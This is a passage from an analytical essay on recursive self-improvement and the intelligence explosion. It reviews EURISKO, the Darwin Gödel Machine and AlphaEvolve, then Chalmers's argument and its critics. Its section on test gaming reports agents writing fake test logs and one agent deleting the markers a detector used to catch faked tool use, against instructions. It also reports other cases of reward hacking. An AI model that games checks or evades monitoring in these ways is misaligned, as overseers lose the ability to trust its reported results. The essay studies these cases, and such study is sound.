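H(Q) is the unpredictability of the text, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and its minimum is zero, when the two are equal. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, and the training doesn't reward it for being better than its parent.

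With limited data, a successor may fail even to reproduce its predecessor. Zenil considers a simple model in which each generation consists of N random draws from the one before. Diversity, defined as the chance that two random picks differ, then falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 draws per generation, about 37 per cent of the original diversity remains after 100 generations. An item that disappears cannot return in later generations. Zenil doesn't claim that neural networks in general behave like this.

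Some outside data can correct the drift, even if its share shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation mixes real data with its parent's output and learns the mixture perfectly. If the share of real data is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the original error shrinks to 1/(t + 1) of its size after t generations, so it approaches zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error only falls towards half its original size. The outcome depends on how much correction accumulates over the generations. The first version of the paper had wrongly assumed that it depended on whether the share of outside data approaches zero.

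Besides human writing, Zenil counts the rules of chess, a proof checker, a program's measured running time and a laboratory experiment as sources of correction, because in each case something outside the model determines the result. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules determined who had won. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion could accept a need for outside correction in this broad sense, because they expect AI systems to run experiments rather than learn only from their own output.

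Zenil's remaining worry is stronger. A fixed score is enough for chess, but a system that keeps improving across many fields must also improve how it judges success. If it rewrites its own standards, it may simply make them easier to meet. Scientists face a similar problem in an unfamiliar field, where they must decide what to measure before they can test anything.

Experiments so far support the need for an independent check. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the check is most reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, and a model's own opinion of its work is the least. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. When models revised their own literary translations, they mainly improved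 fluency and style, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. Chen and colleagues warn that they can see only what the leading AI companies publish, so their survey may miss the most advanced work.

Models can still improve by training on their own answers, at least for a while. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a model attempted each problem several times and treated the most common answer as correct. At first, both its performance and the quality of its self-marking improved. This doesn't conflict with the information argument, because a vote can bring out knowledge that the model has but uses unreliably. With longer training, however, the model learned to get high marks without solving the problems, and its performance suddenly collapsed. A model can get high marks this way by, for instance, giving the same answer every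 time.

### A threshold of introspection

Von Neumann believed that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement stalls below a similar threshold, which they call introspection. To keep improving without outside help, a system would have to simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and use it to choose changes.

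They think current language models show only fragments of this ability. A model normally can't read its own weights, which are far too large to fit into the text it can process at once. The evidence is mixed on whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. In one study that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. Another study, of 21 models, found no such access.

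In the theorem behind the conjecture, Zhang and colleagues prove that if a program can make any chosen edit to any part of itself, and nobody supplies its code from outside, it must contain a full description of itself and a means of using it. That ability is much more demanding than self-improvement, since a system could improve a great deal by editing only some of its parts. They also acknowledge that being able to make any edit doesn't guarantee that the edits will be good.

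They also accept that a system doesn't need this inner description if something outside gives it its own code, though they wouldn't call such a system autonomous. AI systems can easily be in that position, because developers keep a model's code and weights in ordinary files and can let an AI agent open them. The agent could then change a copy, or help build a successor, and test the result without having to simulate itself.

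## What have self-modifying programs achieved?

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves have existed for more than forty years, and several have measurably improved at their tasks. So far, each has worked within limits that people set, though recent systems can change more of themselves than earlier ones could.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began EURISKO in the late 1970s to overcome the limits of his earlier program, AM. AM explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which concepts were worth pursuing. It started with simple ideas about sets and rediscovered prime numbers. But its heuristics became less useful as its concepts grew more advanced, and it couldn't write new ones.

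EURISKO could modify its own heuristics. It stored each heuristic as a record, with separate entries for when the rule applied, what it did and how much it was worth. A heuristic could also work on other heuristics. For example, one might look for rules that usually failed but occasionally produced something valuable, and make narrower versions of them. Rules that led to good results gained worth, and the program then used them more.

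EURISKO's best-known success was in a wargame in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. It tested designs in simulated battles and revised both the designs and its rules for making them. Lenat won the 1981 American national tournament with the resulting fleet, which had a large number of slow ships with many small weapons. He won again in 1982, even though the organisers had changed the rules. He stopped competing after they threatened to abolish the tournament if he won a third time.

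It is hard to tell how much of this the program did. Lenat went through its output during the runs, discarding poor ideas and encouraging good ones. In *EURISKO* (1983), he credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first win and the program with 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone. Nobody tested how well Lenat would have done with the same battle simulator but without the self-modifying rules. He didn't release the code, so for decades other researchers couldn't check his account.

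The program's way of valuing its rules also had a weakness. One rule gained a very high worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good.

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of the success to the notation. AM's mathematical concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Small changes to a heuristic usually produced nonsense until Lenat split the heuristics into many small entries. So an important part of the success came from a person's choice of a notation in which blind changes were often useful. EURISKO also eventually stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that it lacked everyday knowledge, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

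### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have learned from a great deal of human code, so they can propose sensible changes to a program instead of random ones. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this ability to build a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that relies on tests instead of proofs. Their system is a coding agent, a language model connected to tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It can rewrite its own Python code, including its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works, but it can't change the language model's weights.

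In each round, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the agent failed and suggests one general improvement. The agent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts a sample of tasks from either SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real faults in published software, or Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive, and any agent in the archive can produce a new agent in a later round.

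An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only a fifth but has no offspring gets almost the same. The search therefore keeps returning to weak agents that it has neglected, and this paid off. On SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent got worse in rounds 4 and 56 and then recovered to beat everything before it.

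Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds and compared it with three restricted versions. The table gives the percentage of sampled tasks that the best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
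| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row is the most informative about recursive self-improvement, because in that version the agents improve but the agent that edits them stays the same. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the progress didn't depend on better editors. But its gains soon tapered off. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent did all the editing. This is fairly direct evidence that the system had become better at modifying itself.

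The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around 22,000 dollars, roughly twice as much as the restricted runs it was compared with. The Polyglot figure also somewhat overstates the agent's performance, because the researchers picked the best agent by its score on a small sample. That agent solved 30.7 per cent of the whole benchmark, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent.

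The changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the agent learned to replace a particular piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. An open-source agent that people had built with the same language model solved 51 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks, so the system had roughly caught up with human designers.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on Polyglot helped stronger models much less. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the score from 35.6 to only 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues count this as a sign that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one point suggests that they added little to the stronger model.

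### How the system gamed its tests

The language model inside the agent sometimes wrote a fake log of a software test it had never run, and later treated the results as real. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes this as reward hacking. But it may have been a simple error, because SWE-bench runs its own tests and a fake log wouldn't by itself raise the score.

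In a clearer case from a later experiment, researchers gave agents points for not faking tool use. Their software put markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, and a detector checked whether the model had copied those markers into its own text. One agent got a perfect score after two edits because it had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by faking tool use less often.

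Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that agents cheated more often when it wasn't hidden. They caught this case because the archive recorded every edit. When o1 suggested improvements in the main experiment, it had access to the private tests that decided the scores. The researchers checked the edits by hand and found no sign that agents had stored the answers.

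### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) improves other programs rather than its own code. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that runs each new version and gives it a numerical score. Gemini models propose changes, and the system keeps a varied collection of good versions to build on.

One of its results was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dates from 1969. A scorer can check such a result exactly, so the system can try huge numbers of ideas without a person judging each one.

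AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. DeepMind says the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another result sped up a key calculation in training Gemini by 23 per cent, but total training time fell by only 1 per cent because the calculation is a small part of the work.

The second saving creates a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, but the loop is weak. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, and each would probably be harder to find than the last. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that feedback into the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. The data-centre rule is also limited, because it can recover only capacity that would otherwise go to waste.

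Chen and colleagues list later uses of the same method, including one for arranging code in very large data centres. Another system, POISE, searches for new reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models. If one of those algorithms is used to train the model that runs the next search, the feedback loop affects the model's abilities as well as its computing costs.

### Newer systems

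Several later systems relax one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how promising all of an agent's descendants are as a group, because an agent that scores well may still be a poor starting point for further changes. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, instead of between rounds of testing.

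The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a newer system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and that this has brought gains in more than one field. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Chen and colleagues discuss, evolves its agents and their evaluators together, because its designers argue that a fixed test stops being useful as agents improve.

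A-Evolve-Training went furthest towards building a new model. Chen and colleagues describe how it ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model with no person involved. In four rounds over several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and training method, launched the training runs and used the results to select what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came 8th out of roughly 4,000.

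During the run, candidates began to set record scores on the system's internal test without doing any better on the external one. The system then changed its search to penalize candidates for such scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did the opposite when it removed the markers. However, the evidence for this change comes from one reported run, and the system still had an external score to compare with its own.

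Other results are less impressive. SkillsBench tests written procedures that agents can load and follow. Chen and colleagues report that procedures written by people raised success rates on it by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain. Several groups have since tried to close that gap by letting agents revise their procedures after seeing the results.

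### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues call improvement *bounded* if a system gets better against a fixed, outside measure. In *open-ended* improvement, the system also changes the criteria or machinery by which it improves, and there is no fixed outside measure. They classify the improvement in nearly all of the papers they survey as bounded.

By this definition, AlphaEvolve is bounded, because an engineer writes the scorer and AlphaEvolve can't alter it. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, but it is bounded too, because people fixed the benchmark and the search procedure. Zhang and colleagues use "open-ended" to mean that its search keeps a varied archive and explores beyond immediate gains.

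*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls Hyperagents "fully open-ended" because its self-modification procedure is editable. An editable procedure meets only part of Chen and colleagues' definition. A chess program might rewrite both how it plays and how it looks for improvements, but if the results of its games determined which changes it kept, its measure of success would still be fixed from outside. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closer to the definition because its standard of success can also change.

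An open-ended system isn't necessarily better, since it might choose an easy standard. People may also want a fixed measure to tell whether the system has improved.

### Why the gains run out

In most of these systems, the language model stays the same while the software around it changes. Better software can help the model use abilities it already has, for instance by letting it see the right part of a file or try again after a mistake. But if the model can't recognise a good solution, asking it to choose among ten attempts won't help much. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model inside their system limits it, and suggest letting future versions rewrite the model's training as well. A-Evolve-Training shows that an AI system can run at least the later stages of training, but this costs far more than editing a few Python files.

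The gains also depend on a reliable scorer. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded their earlier answers. A single outside check in the third round was enough to increase the amount of new information again.

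Even a reliable scorer doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues report a study by Lin in which models trained repeatedly on programming tasks, using tests that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models' success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The training process itself caused the collapse.

The evidence for a plateau differs between systems. EURISKO stopped producing new ideas, and the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed editor levelled off quickly. The researchers ended the full version's run after 80 rounds and leave open whether it would have kept improving. A score can't rise above 100 per cent, so continued progress would eventually need harder tasks.

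### Has any system sustained its own improvement?

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no architecture has ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He says that in every experiment designed to test the idea, modest gains levelled off after one or two cycles. In his view, the process is ordinary optimisation rather than the runaway redesign Good imagined, because people still define the search space, the measure of success and the way changes arise.

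The remark about one or two cycles was already wrong when he wrote it, because Zhang and colleagues had reported six months earlier that their system was still finding better agents after round 56. The claim that people defined how changes arose in that system is also not quite true, since the agents making the changes were themselves products of earlier changes and did better than the original. El Louadi lists recursive self-improvement as "unobserved" and cites AlphaEvolve among his evidence, but AlphaEvolve had shortened the training of the models it runs on, which is a small instance of it.

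He also points out that yearly spending on AI research rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The rising cost of progress is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion, but MMLU is a poor way to measure it, because a model that already answers nearly 90 per cent of the questions correctly can't gain another 16 points, however much it improves.

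His main claim is stronger because it requires improvement to be sustained, open-ended and autonomous all at once. A-Evolve-Training worked autonomously for weeks, but it ran for only four rounds and pursued an objective that people had set. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved over many more rounds, but against a fixed benchmark and with a fixed model. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator change along with the agents, but this makes long-term progress harder to measure. None of these systems has shown all three qualities together.

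El Louadi treats sixty years without such a result as evidence that none is coming soon. But for most of that time, hardly anyone could seriously attempt it, because no program could read a large body of code and make useful changes to it. EURISKO was a rare exception, and it needed Lenat's help. Chen and colleagues collected papers from 2024 to mid-2026, and 74 per cent of them appeared in 2026, after El Louadi made his claim.

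## What does an intelligence explosion require?

No experiment has yet produced an intelligence explosion or ruled one out, so people still argue about what it would take. Good's original argument leaves most of its assumptions unstated. Chalmers rebuilt it from three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
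2. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Superintelligence could arrive on this timetable even if years of progress are never compressed into a few months. Each premise also assumes that intelligent systems that can create other intelligent systems will do so. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems could prevent that.

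### Getting past the human level

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with the argument from brain emulation, but this doesn't help much with the second. Once a simulation behaves just as a brain does, making it more accurate won't make it more intelligent. The second premise requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because, as Chalmers notes, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because people can nearly always improve a program once it works.

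If emulation came first, it might still help people find an extendible method, since a thousand emulated copies of a good AI researcher could look for one on fast computers. But current AI comes from machine learning, which developers have already extended many times, so the second premise looks more likely to be true now than it did in 2010. A model trained only to imitate human writing might level off near human ability, but developers also reward models for correct answers, and that training doesn't impose the same limit.

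Chalmers notes that a system far below the human level could also start the loop if it were good enough at improving itself or designing other systems, though he doubts that such systems exist.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends most on self-improvement. A machine that is better than its designers at designing machines can build one better than itself, but the next improvement might be much smaller. Chalmers addresses this possibility with the proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

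If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth system is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as intelligent as the people who started the process. A hundredfold increase, which Chalmers suggests might count as superintelligence, would take 49 generations. The thesis therefore needs to hold for only a limited number of generations, and for only one type of system.

Now suppose that each gain is half the one before:

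1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Every system in this series is better than its designer, but the total never exceeds about 1.21 times the starting level. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't imply an explosion. There are cases in between, such as when each generation's gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation number.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
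|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.6 times the start | 117 times | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | No limit, but a hundredfold increase takes more than 10¹⁹ generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Stops at about 1.21 times |

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined the series so that each system exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount. That definition answers McDermott's logical objection, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build such a series. Chalmers thinks the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, but none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

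His own evidence for the thesis is brief. He says that small differences in design ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design, since Turing designed a computer and an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the thesis would hold over dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that the example concerns design skill rather than intelligence, and that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed a computer. Turing's computers may also have been unable to design anything, so the example may not include even one case of a machine designing another.

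The Darwin Gödel Machine provides slightly better evidence, because the agents it improved made better edits than the original agent. But those results come from one narrow kind of work and don't show that editing improved proportionately.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink. AI designers have more freedom, since they can change the learner as well as the lessons. The two arguments have the same form, so form alone can't make Good's argument convincing.

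### Which parts are true by definition?

Some steps in Chalmers's argument are conceptual. An extendible method is, by definition, one that people can extend. If each system is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the gains compound, so the series will eventually pass any level you choose.

The other steps are empirical. People must be able to build human-level AI by a method that can be extended. The gains from each generation must not shrink too quickly, and the generations must be short. Fifty generations take a century if each lasts two years, but less than a year if each lasts a week. Chalmers expects later generations to be shorter because the designers will be running on fast hardware, which is also an empirical claim.

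How to measure intelligence is a conceptual question, but the answer affects the empirical ones. Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works on one scale, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. On a logarithmic scale, for example, repeated gains of 10 per cent become equal steps, so each is a smaller share of the total than the last. He therefore requires a scale that roughly matches the ordinary meaning of intelligence, but this requirement leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

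### Design ability and other abilities

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a single measure of intelligence. It involves two abilities. The first is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be like this. The second is an ability that people fear or value for its own sake, such as the ability to do science or make weapons. An explosion in programming ability matters only if it also increases the second ability.

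The connection between programming ability and scientific ability can be fairly loose. It is enough if some increase in programming ability, however large, would bring the required increase in scientific ability. The connection can also be indirect, since a superb programmer that knew nothing about chemistry might be able to build a system that was good at it. Chalmers gives the example that better designers won't necessarily be happier but may be better at creating happy systems.

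### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers divides the possible obstacles into three kinds. The first kind, structural obstacles, would mean that no suitable ability amplifies itself. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. He considers shrinking gains the most serious of these possibilities, and he would be surprised if evolution had recently stopped close to the upper limit. A designer who makes only small changes might get stuck when every small change makes the system worse, but designers can also see a promising design that is quite different from the current one and switch to it directly.

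Correlation obstacles arise if improving the self-amplifying ability does little to improve other abilities. For example, AI systems might become extraordinarily good at writing programs without getting much better at curing diseases or winning wars.

Manifestation obstacles keep systems that could create better ones from doing so. They might run out of energy or money, or people might ban the research. AI systems might also refuse to build successors, as Salib suggested they would if they couldn't be sure of the successors' goals. Chalmers thinks obstacles involving motives are the most likely to prevent an explosion, though he finds it far from obvious that they will. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to stop such research, they generally thought it wouldn't, for fear that another country would get there first.

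Chalmers suggests that a single system strongly disposed to create better ones might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, even if everyone else were reluctant. But he adds that if other systems had passed the human level first, they might be able to restrain it.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

A computer that thinks twice as fast isn't necessarily more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter imagines a simulated world full of intelligent programs, running on computers that keep getting faster. If everything in the simulation speeds up together, the inhabitants won't notice any change, except that the world outside appears to slow down. People outside will see the inhabitants speed up until nobody can follow them, and may eventually see only noise. So speed could increase enormously without anyone, inside or outside, observing an intelligence explosion.

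The extra computing power could create more inhabitants instead. No individual would then become more intelligent, but the society might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant.

Chalmers doubts that an explosion would be so hard to notice. Some processes would probably not speed up, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with those. Better algorithms would also change how they thought as well as how fast. He agrees that outsiders probably couldn't observe the whole process, but they might notice its early effects on their world if they survived them.

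Speeding up a thinker helps if its surroundings don't speed up too, because it then has longer to consider each observation. Hutter suspects that this benefit is limited. A doctor who could spend a year thinking about every blood test would make better diagnoses, but she still couldn't find out what the test hadn't measured.

The distinction may also matter less in practice than in theory. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. If so, very large numbers of very fast AI systems could have much of the effect of an intelligence explosion even if the proportionality thesis is false.

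Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play more intelligently than a player who never makes a mistake, however fast they think. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer can search far enough to find it. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that Hutter and Legg proposed. No computer could run AIXI, but real systems could get closer and closer to it.

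Suppose perfect play scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so each improvement is smaller than the last. If we instead measure ability as 1/(1 − s), where s is the score, the same programs get 10, 100 and 1,000, and their ability appears to explode. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, though he adds that a tiny advantage might still decide which of two systems wins. An upper limit therefore doesn't rule out a rapid rise from the human level unless people are already close to the limit, which Hutter doubts but says he can't exclude.

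### Effort and difficulty

In Bostrom's account, the speed of progress depends on a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to get one more unit of improvement. If a laboratory doubles its effort but each further improvement takes twice as much, it will progress at the same rate as before. An intelligence explosion requires optimisation power to grow much faster than recalcitrance, or recalcitrance to fall.

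Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. The builders of the first brain emulation could probably simplify it soon afterwards to make it run faster. An AI system could absorb the contents of the Library of Congress, or run on more and better computers. Thorstad finds all of this plausible, but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has gained only limited capability from it. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever idea about software might be all that is missing, or that AI systems might improve themselves rapidly once their general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

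Bostrom makes a more specific historical argument. Suppose a system's ability doubles every 18 months while the effort to improve it stays roughly constant. The second doubling adds twice as much ability as the first for the same effort, so each unit of improvement must be getting easier. If the system then starts contributing to its own design, effort rises while difficulty falls. Under Bostrom's assumptions, ability grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

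Bostrom bases the 18-month figure on advances in software and on Moore's law, the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Thorstad answers that intelligence has not grown as fast as the number of transistors, and that research effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. These corrections undermine Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance falls. They don't show that an explosion is impossible, because AI might increase research effort by more than the difficulty rises.

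### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He grants that AI may approach the human level, but gives five reasons to doubt that such growth would follow.

Thorstad argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often stops. A 1960 study fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, replies that some studies find economic growth accelerating over most of human history, so further acceleration might not be so extraordinary.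 This makes the claim somewhat less extraordinary, but economic output isn't intelligence, and the historical acceleration took thousands of years.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He thinks the decline comes from the problems themselves, so AIs doing research would face it too.

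Ideas would probably get harder to find, but this slows growth only if the difficulty rises faster than the research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that they get twice as much done each time their ability doubles, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress still accelerates in the first.

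Moore's law shows how different the two rates of growth can be. Research effort grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but a doubling every two years over that period would multiply the number of transistors about three million times. If the researchers had been programs whose output rose in proportion to the number of transistors, their effort would easily have outgrown the difficulty of the research. This assumption is generous because a faster computer doesn't bring proportionately more insight, and chip research also needs factories and experiments.

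Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to slow self-improvement. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work as much as they like but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. The same applies to AI development, which depends on mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. But the size of the bottleneck matters more than whether there is one. A tenfold speedup would still fit five years of progress into six months, which would count as a limited intelligence explosion. If half the work couldn't be sped up, progress could at most double in speed.

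Physical limits are another reason for doubt. Thorstad notes that the best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits and that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of resources, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI. Better software can also make more use of existing chips, as AlphaEvolve has done, but that may not be enough for an explosion. Even Hutter, whom Chalmers counts among the idea's most enthusiastic supporters, thinks an explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed.

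Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

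This is good evidence against treating computing power as a measure of intelligence, but whether progress counts as "linear" depends on the scale. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. An 800-point advantage raises that ratio to about a hundred to one, so a steady gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the ratio. Neither Elo points nor the ratio measures how much better a stronger system would be at designing its successor, which is the subject of the proportionality thesis.

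### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

The AI researcher François Chollet questions whether intelligence can grow inside a single machine. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that a mind is intelligent only in combination with a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities, even if they were born with ordinary brains. Most of what an educated adult can do depends on language, books and tools that other people created over thousands of years. In Chollet's view, civilisation as a whole improves itself, and a better brain would be only a small part of it. He adds that science already uses its results in further research, yet seems to progress at a roughly steady pace even though the resources devoted to it keep growing.

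Chalmers had already argued that developers could give an AI system a culture by surrounding it with other intelligent systems, just as they could give it a body. Language models also start with much of human culture because they learn from human writing.

Chollet's argument is strongest against the idea of a single machine redesigning itself in isolation. A million AI systems that did research and read each other's results would be more like an addition to civilisation than a single improved brain. They would still have to wait for experiments and factories, so how much they could speed up progress would depend partly on the bottlenecks Thorstad describes.

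### How long would it have to last?

Thorstad's hypothesis requires growth to continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Another commenter on *Summary* asks why explosive growth would need to last more than a few days. A reply compares a short burst to the growth of the world's population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. The commenter answers that the break would come when humans were no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer controlled their own future, regardless of how much growth followed.

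They disagree partly because they are discussing different claims. *rebooting the singularity*, a post announcing a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, describes the hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This weaker claim could be true even if Thorstad is right that sustained growth is unlikely. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends a similar position. It argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that recursive self-improvement could, within a short time, change AI abilities in ways that matter for safety.

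Suppose that AI systems help researchers make five years of progress in six months, and then the easy improvements run out. AI would not have become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so Thorstad's hypothesis would be false. But a safety team would have had only six months to learn how to test and control the new systems, instead of the five years it had expected.

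## How strong must the feedback be?

Better AI adds to the research effort, but research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Whether AI could fit five years of progress into six months depends on which effect is stronger. Economists compare the two with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general, and several recent papers apply it to AI.

### The growth equations

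Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In Jones's equation, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

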